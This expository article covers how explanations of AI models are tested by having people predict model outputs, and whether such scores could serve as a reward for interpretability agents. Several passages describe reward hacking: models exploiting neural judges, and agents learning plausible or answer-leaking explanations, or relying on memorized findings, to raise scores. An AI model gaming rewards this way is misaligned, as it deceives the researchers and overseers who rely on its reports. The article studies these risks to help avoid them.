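# Testing whether explanations help people predict AI models, and using the test as a reward for interpretability agents

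## What interpretability agents produce and why their reward is hard to define

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model produces the outputs it does. This is difficult because a modern model's behavior comes from millions or billions of numerical weights rather than handwritten rules. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs are good, but it doesn't show what each one does. Researchers therefore run experiments on the model, form hypotheses, and write an explanation for other people to read. This takes a lot of expert time, and in recent years researchers have started delegating parts of the work to interpretability agents, which are AI systems that run experiments on a *target model* (the model whose behavior someone wants explained) and write up what they find.

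An early interpretability agent was MAIA, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). It is a vision-language model with tools for making and editing inputs and for summarizing experimental results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent agent, built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1, that studies individual components of older language models such as GPT-2. In each round, the agent reviews the results of its last experiments, writes three to five hypotheses about what the component does, and chooses the next experiments. For example, it might replace the component's output with the output from a different prompt and check whether the model's answer changes. When it stops requesting experiments, it returns a short description of the component's role with the main evidence. The agent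 made an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component.

What comes out at the end can take several forms:

- A feature attribution scores the parts of an input by how much each contributed to the output. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested on people, fits a simple linear model to the target model's behavior around one input and lists the words or fields with their weights.
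- A written rationale is prose that gives reasons for an output, often from the target model itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked language models to judge, among other things, whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain the answer.
- A concept or feature description puts into words what some internal part of the model responds to. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that extracts such features from a language model, then drafts, tests and redrafts a description of each, with a default target of 80% accuracy on the tests.
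- A description of general behavior covers what the model tends to do across many inputs. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that its makers planted, and an investigator agent has to identify the behavior.

Attributions and rationales mostly concern a single decision, such as why a bank's model rejected one loan application. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this local interpretability and contrast it with global interpretability, which is knowledge of general patterns. They expect people to need global interpretability to do science or detect bias. Safety auditors need it too. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic audited it for tendencies such as sycophancy and hidden goals. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes agents for that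 kind of work.

### Two explanations of a refund model

In an invented example, a company uses a model to approve or refuse refund requests, and an agent produces two candidate explanations of the model's decisions. Explanation A is "The model refuses when the customer mentions a lawyer," and explanation B is "The model weighs each request carefully and refuses the unjustified ones."

Both explanations sound reasonable, and B may well sound better, at least to the company. Suppose a reader then sees a new request, in which a customer returns a kettle that broke within a week and adds that her lawyer advised her to ask for the money back. A reader who has A predicts a refusal. If the reader has B instead, they must decide whether the request is justified, presumably decide that it is, and predict an approval. But that prediction is based on what the reader would do. B would fit any refund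 model, good or bad, so it cannot help anyone tell this one from the others.

A is far from complete, since it doesn't cover requests that don't mention a lawyer. It might even be false, but it is specific enough to test.

### Plausible, faithful, or useful for prediction

A and B are equally plausible, meaning that they seem equally convincing to the person reading them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. They criticize researchers for often conflating the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents how the model made the forecast, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

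Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, a traffic dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive straight on, and its explanation appealed to a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When they swapped the genders, the model swerved, so the men died in both versions. Its explanation would have led readers to predict that it would drive straight on again.

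The swapped dilemma tested a further property, whether an explanation is useful for prediction. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. Mayne and colleagues tie this to faithfulness on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs.

The reverse doesn't follow, though, because an explanation can predict well and still be wrong. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the refund model reacts to stiff, formal phrasing, and that customers who mention lawyers nearly always write that way. Explanation A would then predict very well on ordinary requests while naming the wrong cause. Only an unusual request would expose the error, such as one written in stiff phrasing that doesn't mention a lawyer.

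Jacovi and Goldberg are more critical, holding that a user's performance with an explanation is unrelated to its faithfulness. They illustrate this with an invented explanation system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look better, so they do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. This is a good objection to tests in which the user decides whether to accept the model's answer. It has less force against tests in which the user predicts the model's output on some *other* input, because random words don't help with that. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this second kind of test separately, and trace it to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't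 endorse the assumption, and the refund case gives a reason to doubt it, because a model that reacts to lawyers and a model that reacts to stiff phrasing would agree on nearly every request that real customers send.

So prediction is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Its attraction is that somebody can count the right answers.

### Training an agent from a reward

Counting matters because such agents might learn to explain well through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces an output, a procedure scores the output with a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training does not push the model to improve on anything the reward leaves out.

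The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized a version in which outputs compete against each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in that work), a scoring procedure gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes how far each answer stands above or below its group of $G$ answers:

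$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes an answer more likely in future if its $A_i$, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

In an invented example, the agent writes four explanations of the refund model, and people who read them correctly predict 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% of the model's decisions, respectively. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training pushes the agent toward the first explanation and away from the last.

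Under this formula, if every candidate earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes almost nothing to learning. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Four explanations in the style of B, none of which changes how well readers predict the model, would be such a group. Because the formula also divides by the spread, rewards of 71, 70, 70 and 69 yield the same advantages as 90, 70, 70 and 50. If the one-point differences are luck, the agent still learns from them as strongly as it would from 20-point differences.

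DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. That is about 5.3 million scored answers, too many for a panel of people to read. DeepSeek could score them automatically because its tasks had mechanical checks. A rule compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, and test cases check whether a program works. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge for these tasks because it had seen models at this scale learn to exploit such judges. This is an instance of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

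*DeepSeek-R1* calls further scaling of pure reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists. In the final training of R1, DeepSeek used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. An explanation of a model is much closer to writing than to a math answer.

One way to check an agent's explanations is to compare them with those of human experts. Haklay and colleagues did this for six published analyses, using GPT-5 to decide which expert description each of the agent's explanations matched. The agent looked competitive, but a review of the disagreements showed that the expert descriptions were not always reliable. For example, the literature described one component of a small model as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just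 before the current one, but in 150 fresh examples it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Agreement was not reliable evidence of investigation either, because Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published findings and could guess others from superficial cues without needing the experiments. As a reward, agreement with experts would favor recall over investigation, and it would be unavailable for any model that no expert has yet explained.

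When researchers plant a behavior in a model, as in *AuditBench*, they know the correct answer. That makes planted behaviors useful for practice, but the model a company deploys has no known correct answer to check against.

Another option is to ask people which explanation they prefer, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Preference is also a poor measure of usefulness. In Hase and Bansal's experiments, users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. Reinforcement learning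 with approval as the reward creates this incentive directly, because it rewards the agent for explanations that people like, whether or not they are faithful.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels in 2017, and their scheme still shows the choice fairly well.

The most direct level, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to diagnose patients. For the refund model, the company's support staff would use A or B to find customers whom the model had wrongly refused, and the score would be the number they found. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations by human experts as the baseline. This level gives the strongest evidence because it tests explanations in their intended use, but it is slow and expensive.

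Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three such tasks. In the first, people choose the better of two explanations, which is the preference measure again. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they consider how editing the input would change the output. Hase and Bansal's version of counterfactual simulation is easier to score because people see an input with its output and then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

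Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly where human experiments have already validated the proxy. They also remark that once the proxy is formalized, only an optimization problem remains. This makes functionally-grounded evaluation convenient for reinforcement learning but also dangerous, because the optimizer works only on the proxy.

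*Agentic-imodels* (2026) already uses a prediction test to guide a coding agent as it designs new prediction models for tabular data over repeated rounds. Instead of running experiments with people, it tests whether a language model can work out another model's predictions from that model's text alone. The agent builds readable models from scratch, which is easier than explaining a large network that already exists, and a language model's success at prediction is still a stand-in for a person's.

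Forward and counterfactual simulation with human readers fall between the extremes. Both produce a score without an expert answer key, because readers' predictions are checked against the target model's own outputs. The score depends on what readers can do with the explanation rather than whether they like it. The natural score is the simulatability gain, which is readers' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that readers correctly predict 60% of the refund model's decisions unaided, 85% after reading A and 60% after reading B. The gain is then 25 percentage points for A and zero for B. If this gain were the agent's reward, the agent might learn to write more explanations like A, or it might find some other text that raises the same number.

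## Choosing the reader's task and building a fair test

Predicting a model's outputs is one of several things a reader might do with an explanation. The choice of task matters for training because an agent rewarded on one task may not get better at helping people with another.

### Five tasks for a reader

In forward simulation of the refund model, the reader sees a new request and predicts whether the model will answer "approve" or "refuse". A reader who does this well has usually learned something that applies to requests nobody explained. What they learned may be wrong, as with explanation A if the model really reacts to stiff phrasing. A reader with good judgment may also do well without having learned anything, because if the model mostly makes the right decision, they can predict most of its outputs by working out what that decision is.

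Counterfactual simulation starts from an input whose output the reader already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had the reader look for a change that would produce a different output, such as what the customer with the broken kettle would have to delete from her message to get her money back. Hase and Bansal had the experimenter make the change instead, because asking readers for creative changes doesn't scale. Recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines the task the same way. Success suggests that the reader knows which details of this input matter to the model, but it is much weaker evidence that they understand how the model treats inputs that look quite different.

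Neither simulation task requires the reader to decide what a correct refund decision would be, so a reader could predict every refusal without noticing that some are unfair.

Spotting errors is closer to an auditor's job. The reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and judges whether the output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim list better error identification among the real-world goals an explanation might serve. This task requires the experimenter to know the right answers, and the score depends on the reader's knowledge of the subject matter as well as of the model. An experienced support worker might recognize a wrongful refusal without any explanation, while someone who understands the model perfectly might miss it because they don't know the company's refund policy.

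When the task is correcting outputs, the reader either keeps or overrules the model's answer, and the score is the accuracy of these final decisions. This is probably what the company cares about most. But a reader can score well by accepting every answer. If the model is right on 90% of requests (an invented figure), this reader will be too. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system of random highlights would also do very well on this task.

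The most demanding task is repair, in which the reader changes the model so that it stops making a particular mistake. They might remove an input field, add training examples or alter an internal part. A successful repair can be strong evidence that the explanation named a real cause. If the company removes every mention of lawyers from incoming requests and the model still refuses the stiffly worded ones, Explanation A was wrong, however well it predicted. The evidence is not always this clear, because a repair can fail when the repair method is poor, and new training examples might fix a fault even if the explanation was wrong. Each attempt also takes engineering work and produces a new model that somebody has to test.

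A good prediction score does not prove that readers will make better decisions, because people can do well at one of these tasks and poorly at another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that stand-in tasks can mislead researchers who evaluate explainable AI. Simulation is still the natural starting point for a reward because it is the easiest of the five tasks to score.

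### Why not just run the model?

An obvious objection to simulation is that anyone who wants to know what the refund model does with a request can run the model on it, so there is no need to ask a person to guess. This is right for an input that is already in hand. Running the model then works better than any explanation, and the experimenter does this to mark the readers' predictions.

But running the model only shows what it does on inputs somebody thought to try. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that complex systems can almost never be tested completely, because nobody can list every scenario in which they might fail. The company could replay ten thousand old requests, find nothing odd, and never learn about lawyers because none of those requests mentioned one. A reader who has explanation A knows what to try next. Simulation tests check whether readers have gained that kind of knowledge,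 and their predictions aren't meant to replace the model.

Part of the objection still holds, though. People can also learn about the model by watching it handle a batch of inputs, often with little effort. An explanation should therefore be more useful than a few examples of the model's behavior, and a fair test should compare it with those examples rather than with no information. The test items are also inputs that somebody thought of, so a high score is weaker evidence about the strange cases that worry an auditor most.

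### Hase and Bansal's four safeguards

Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment is a good worked example, although its target models were tiny by current standards. One model classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. The other used personal details such as education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment was the first to combine four design choices, each of which rules out one way a bad explanation could score well.

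Readers made predictions on different items from the ones they had seen explained. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's description of forward simulation, the reader gets an explanation of the same input whose output they must predict. Many explanation methods make this task trivial because the explanation gives away the output. A LIME explanation, for example, includes a predicted output. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that had used the same items for explanation and prediction. *ConSim* (2025), a later framework for such tests, also separates the two sets of items. The reader studies some samples with the model's outputs in a learning phase, then predicts the outputs for other samples.

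As a control, readers also took the test on the same items without explanations. Hase and Bansal write that no earlier evaluation had made this comparison. Without such a baseline, 85% accuracy might reflect either good explanations or easy questions.

The result depends on what readers see in the control condition. In their usual control, Mayne and colleagues show a simulated reader (a language model that takes the reader's place) the original input and the target model's answer, and withhold only the explanation. In a side experiment with six Qwen 3 models, they compared this with a baseline that withheld the input and answer too. Against this second baseline, the smallest model's explanations seemed to help the most. That model gave the same answer to almost everything, so a reader could learn a lot about it from its answers alone.

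Hase and Bansal then balanced the items by whether the model was right. Their income model was correct on 83% of ordinary records, so on an unbalanced test, a reader who was good at guessing people's incomes could have predicted up to 83% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. They used equal numbers of correct "yes", incorrect "yes", correct "no" and incorrect "no" outputs, so a reader who always gives the true answer scores only 50%. The drawback is that the model's errors are far more common in the test than in ordinary use.

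Finally, readers had to answer every item. Suppose an explanation of the refund model covers only 2 requests in 100, but covers those two perfectly. It scores 100% if readers may skip the rest, but about 61% if they must answer everything and get 60% of the other 98 right. The lower score is a better measure of how much the explanation helped them. This matters for methods like Anchor, whose rules are reliable where they apply but may apply to very few inputs.

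### The two tests

The forward test had four phases:

1. Readers studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. They could not look back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs as in phase 2.

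The counterfactual test was shorter. Readers saw up to 32 inputs, each with its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for each edited version, then repeated the items with explanations of the model's original outputs. In half of the items, the edit left the model's output unchanged, so a reader who always answered "same as before" would score 50%.

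The effect of an explanation is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. This claim is slightly too strong because every reader made predictions without explanations first. By the second round, readers had practiced on the same items, and in the forward test they had also seen the examples twice. A second group given a placebo explanation in the later round would have shown how much of the change came from practice. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about this target model. Explanation B in the refund case would serve as one.

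The readers were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and were paid $15 an hour. Hase and Bansal excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten students came back for another test with a different dataset and explanation method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

Each test used one of five explanation methods: LIME, Anchor, prototype, decision boundary, or a composite of the other four. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. The prototype method is a model that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one as its explanation. The decision boundary method shows a short series of edits that would flip the output.

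### What the experiment found

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Each dataset column pools both tests, and each test column pools both datasets.

| | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
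| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty changes are clearly different from zero. LIME improved predictions on the income records by 11.25 points (p = .014), and the prototype method improved them in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = .032). The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Even if no method worked, about one of the twenty comparisons would have a p-value below the usual threshold of .05, so neither result is secure on its own.

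The other eighteen results do not show that the explanations were useless. Most of the intervals extend at least about 9 points either way, because each combination of method and dataset had only about four tests. The composite method on movie reviews, for example, might have lowered accuracy by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 15. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

The prototype method helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that its explanations may only be useful alongside the input. In the forward test, readers had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples in a later round without looking back, which some said was hard. This kind of forward test therefore partly measures memory. Letting readers keep the explanation in front of them would remove the problem and suit an interpretability agent that writes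 one short description of a model's general behavior.

Readers also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating on movie reviews, 4.78, and improved prediction accuracy there by about one percentage point. Hase and Bansal then checked whether readers were more likely to get an item right in the counterfactual test when they rated its explanation more highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for movie reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Ratings and accuracy may still be weakly related, but a relationship this weak would make ratings a poor substitute for the test.

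### When the explanation gives away the answer

Some experimenters want to test an explanation on the same decision that it explains. Suppose the refund company shows a reader the kettle request with the explanation "The model refused because the request did not meet its standard for approval", then asks what the model decided. Every reader will correctly answer "refuse", but they would also do so if the explanation were only the word "refused". This problem is called label leakage, and it occurs when an explanation reveals the answer to a test item without conveying how the model reaches it.

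Throwing out every explanation that reveals the output would discard useful ones. "The model refused because the customer mentioned a lawyer" reveals the output, but it also gives a reason that the reader can apply to other cases. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 85% of the explanations people wrote for one dataset of commonsense questions give away the answer, as do about 97% of those for a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

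Their alternative score keeps the leaking explanations but stops them from dominating the result. It relies on a simulated reader, for which they used T5-Base, a small language model trained to predict the target model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the simulated reader could later predict from both or from either one alone.

For each item $i$, let $a_i$ equal 1 if the simulated reader predicts the target model's output correctly from the input and the explanation together, and 0 if it does not. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. An explanation counts as leaking, written $k_i = 1$, if the simulated reader can predict the output correctly from the explanation alone. Otherwise $k_i = 0$. With $n_0$ items that don't leak and $n_1$ items that do, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is:

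$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{k_i=0}(a_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{k_i=1}(a_i - b_i)\right]$$

Each of the two terms in the brackets is the ordinary simulatability gain for one group of items. In an invented test with 100 explanations, 80 leak the answer. On those 80 items, the simulated reader gets 48 right without the explanation and 76 with it, a gain of 35 percentage points. On the other 20, it gets 12 right without the explanation and 11 with it, a loss of 5 points. The plain gain over all 100 items is 27 points, because accuracy rises from 60% to 87%. The leakage-adjusted score is (35 − 5) / 2 = 15 points. It is lower because the explanations didn't help when they didn't give the answer away.

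Adjusting for leakage can reverse the verdict. In the sentence dataset, Hase and colleagues had one model produce explanations without conditioning them on its answer. The simulated reader predicted 93.72% of that model's outputs when given the explanations, but the leakage-adjusted score was −15.83 points. The explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulated reader. Human explanations in the same dataset scored 4.31 points, with an accuracy of 98.36%.

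The score also has weaknesses. If 97% of the explanations leak, the remaining 3% of items determine half of the result, and if all of them leak, the score is undefined. The leakage test is also crude. With only two possible outputs, as in the refund case, a simulated reader that learned nothing from the explanation would still guess right about half the time, and the formula would count those guesses as leaks. Three of the researchers checked the procedure by doing the simulated reader's job themselves on 600 items. They could guess the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5-Base had classed as not leaking. Their item-by-item scores agreed only moderately with the automatic ones (a rank correlation of 0.29).

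Hase and colleagues also collected 902 quality ratings from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, whereas the leakage-adjusted score showed little relation to the ratings. Training an agent on such ratings would presumably teach it to give away answers. Hase and colleagues tried training on the adjusted score instead, but for an agent that describes a model's general behavior, it seems simpler to test readers on decisions that the explanation doesn't cover.

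### Choosing the edited inputs

A counterfactual test requires choosing what to edit. Hase and Bansal chose largely at random. For each input, they generated 10,000 random variations and picked one on which the model gave the output they needed, either the same as before or the opposite. The variations changed one to three fields in income records and replaced up to about five words in movie reviews with words of related meaning.

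The edits could produce odd sentences. "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model's output flipped from positive to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were correct after readers had seen an explanation. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed, so its rule no longer applied. Hase and Bansal concede that no real reviewer would write such sentences, but defend using them because the model will handle such inputs in some way and they wanted to assess all of its possible behavior.

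Mayne and colleagues consider the choice of edited inputs critical to the test's validity and describe three pitfalls in earlier work.

One mistake is to change too little of the input. Many tests alter a single feature at a time, so they can't show whether the explanation captures how features combine. The refund model might refuse a customer who mentions a lawyer only if the item is expensive. If the edit only deletes the mention of a lawyer from a request about an expensive item, a reader using explanation A will still predict the result correctly, and the test won't expose what the explanation omits. Small changes can also make the test questions too easy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that when an edited question was nearly a paraphrase of the original, many people predicted the same answer again and were right, which left the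 explanation little room to help.

Another problem is a change that makes the input unnatural or incoherent. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier automatic method to a breast cancer dataset and got a patient aged between 30 and 39 who had gone through menopause at or after 40. The method had changed only her age. In an employment dataset, it changed a man's job to an executive position but kept his entry-level salary. A reader cannot sensibly apply an explanation to a patient who could not exist, so a wrong prediction about her is little evidence about the explanation's quality.

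The last pitfall is changing the question so that it tests knowledge outside the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take their example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The edited question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

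*Do Models Explain Themselves?* requires readers to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and to use their own knowledge only to fill in what it leaves out. A reader told that "omnivores can use chopsticks" should use the fact that pigs are omnivores to predict that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. If the model wrongly believes that pigs are not omnivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but the test will still count the prediction as a failure. The paper justifies the rule on the grounds that checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long.

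Mayne and colleagues' own solution is to use real records instead of edited ones. For each record in a dataset, they search for others that differ from it in at most two fields, after grouping numbers such as ages into ranges. They keep a record only if it has enough of these neighbors and the neighbors' true labels are reasonably mixed. Every test input is then a case that occurs in the data, and it can differ from the original record in more than one field. Their ethical dilemmas have no fixed fields, so they needed a separate procedure. The limit on distance matters because, in a further experiment, the benefit of explanations shrank as they allowed more fields to differ.

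Real neighbors rarely separate causes that usually occur together, such as lawyers and stiff phrasing in the refund case. Someone will probably have to write unusual but coherent requests that separate them. A sensible test might draw most of its items from real data and add a smaller number designed for this purpose.

Hong and Roth's experiment shows how much the choice of edits can matter. They asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer edited yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanations. Overall accuracy rose only slightly with explanations, from 61.4% to 63.4%. But accuracy before seeing any explanation varied widely with the kind of edit. People were right 82% of the time when the edit changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time, worse than chance, when it reversed a background assumption of the question. Across seven kinds of edit,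 the change after reading explanations ranged from −2 to +6 points. With 100 questions for each kind, these changes amount to only a few answers, so they don't establish which kind of edit is best.

They do suggest that scores from different sets of edits are not comparable. If readers of an agent's four candidate explanations got different test items, one candidate could win only because its readers had easier items. Hase and Bansal avoided this by giving all readers of a dataset the same items, both before and after they saw the explanations. A reward that ranks explanations would need the same arrangement.

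## What people could predict after reading an explanation

Researchers have tested explanations on human readers since at least 2018, when the models being explained were small and most explanations were heat maps or highlighted words. Language models now write their own explanations in fluent prose, but researchers have tested these explanations on far fewer people.

### A model that answers questions about pictures

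Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a visual question answering model, which answers a question about a picture by picking one of 1,000 possible answers. The model was weak by current standards, but its answers followed regular patterns. If someone asked about the color of a soda can, it might name the most prominent color in the picture, even when the picture contained no can. A person who noticed such patterns could predict the model's answers fairly well.

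The readers were 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 pictures, 50 for practice and then 50 as a test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Some groups found out after each practice picture what the model had done. Some also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the picture regions and question words the model attended to, or a heat map from a method called Grad-CAM.

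Without feedback, workers correctly predicted whether the model would be right or wrong 62.66% of the time, compared with 58.29% for always guessing "correct". Feedback raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points. When workers predicted the model's exact answer, feedback raised their accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%.

Explanations made no statistically significant difference on either task, whether workers saw them with feedback in both phases, with feedback in practice only, or without any feedback in the test. The 95% confidence intervals with and without explanations overlapped heavily, so a gain as large as the one from feedback is very unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points.

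Some of the explanations may have contained little useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures. It was right 81% of the time when given the model's confidence in all 1,000 answers, and 61.43% of the time when given only the top five confidence values, which is roughly what the bar chart showed. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

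### Guessing and editing hotel reviews

After Hase and Bansal's mostly inconclusive results, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tried to give readers a better chance of predicting a model in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021). Their target models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so readers couldn't predict the models well just by working out the correct answer. One was a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Researchers often consider such models easy to interpret. The other was BERT, an early language model.

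Arora and colleagues recruited 173 Mechanical Turk workers and split them into seven groups of about 25. Over 90 minutes, each worker went through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review until the model changed its answer, without altering what the review said about the stay. They could see the model's confidence change as they typed. In training, an explanation appeared after the guess. A test review without explanations followed every two training reviews, so workers didn't have to remember much for long. Workers made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for roughly 225 different texts.

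For the linear model, people saw the model's own word weights as highlights. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients, which also scores each word's contribution to one output. The remaining two groups saw highlights showing the word weights of a linear "student" model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. The student gave the same answer as BERT on 88.2% of its training reviews. One of these two groups also saw a fixed list of cue words, the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each answer.

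The table shows how often workers guessed the output correctly and how often they got the model to change its answer on the test reviews. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Target model | Explanation in training | Correct guesses (%) | Changed answers in test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1 (50.0 to 57.0) | 15.0 (10.8 to 19.4) |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5 (51.0 to 58.0) | 16.0 (10.8 to 21.6) |
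| BERT | None | 57.1 (54.0 to 61.0) | 12.4 (7.6 to 18.1) |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4 (53.0 to 60.0) | 7.7 (4.4 to 11.3) |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6 (54.0 to 60.0) | 13.6 (8.2 to 19.3) |
| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5 (57.0 to 64.0) | 21.3 (15.7 to 27.4) |
| BERT | Student's word weights and cue words | 55.7 (51.0 to 60.0) | 31.6 (23.2 to 40.8) |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than a coin toss. Even the exact weights of the linear model added only an estimated 2.3 points (interval −2.1 to 6.7). The largest estimated gain was 3.4 points, from the student's word weights, with an interval reaching 8.8. So a gain of ten points or more is unlikely for any of these explanations, but a small gain is possible.

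Seeing the cue words did help workers edit reviews to change BERT's answer. They succeeded on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group, but they were no better at guessing its outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and answers without understanding how all the words combine. That seems right, because a worker who knows that "my" and "family" point toward "fake" can delete them and watch the confidence fall, but to predict the output she has to weigh them against every other word in the review. This account also fits an earlier experiment that Arora and colleagues cite, in which people could predict a linear model of property prices with two inputs but not one with eight.

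The other editing results are weaker. According to the paper's text, the linear model's weights helped workers reduce its confidence by a further 3 points in the test, which was significant at the .05 level. But the interval in the table of estimates is −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero. Integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were on the screen.

If simulatability gain had been the reward in this experiment, the list of cue words would have received zero reward, even though people learned something true about BERT from it that they could act on. Training an agent on that reward would not encourage it to write such a list.

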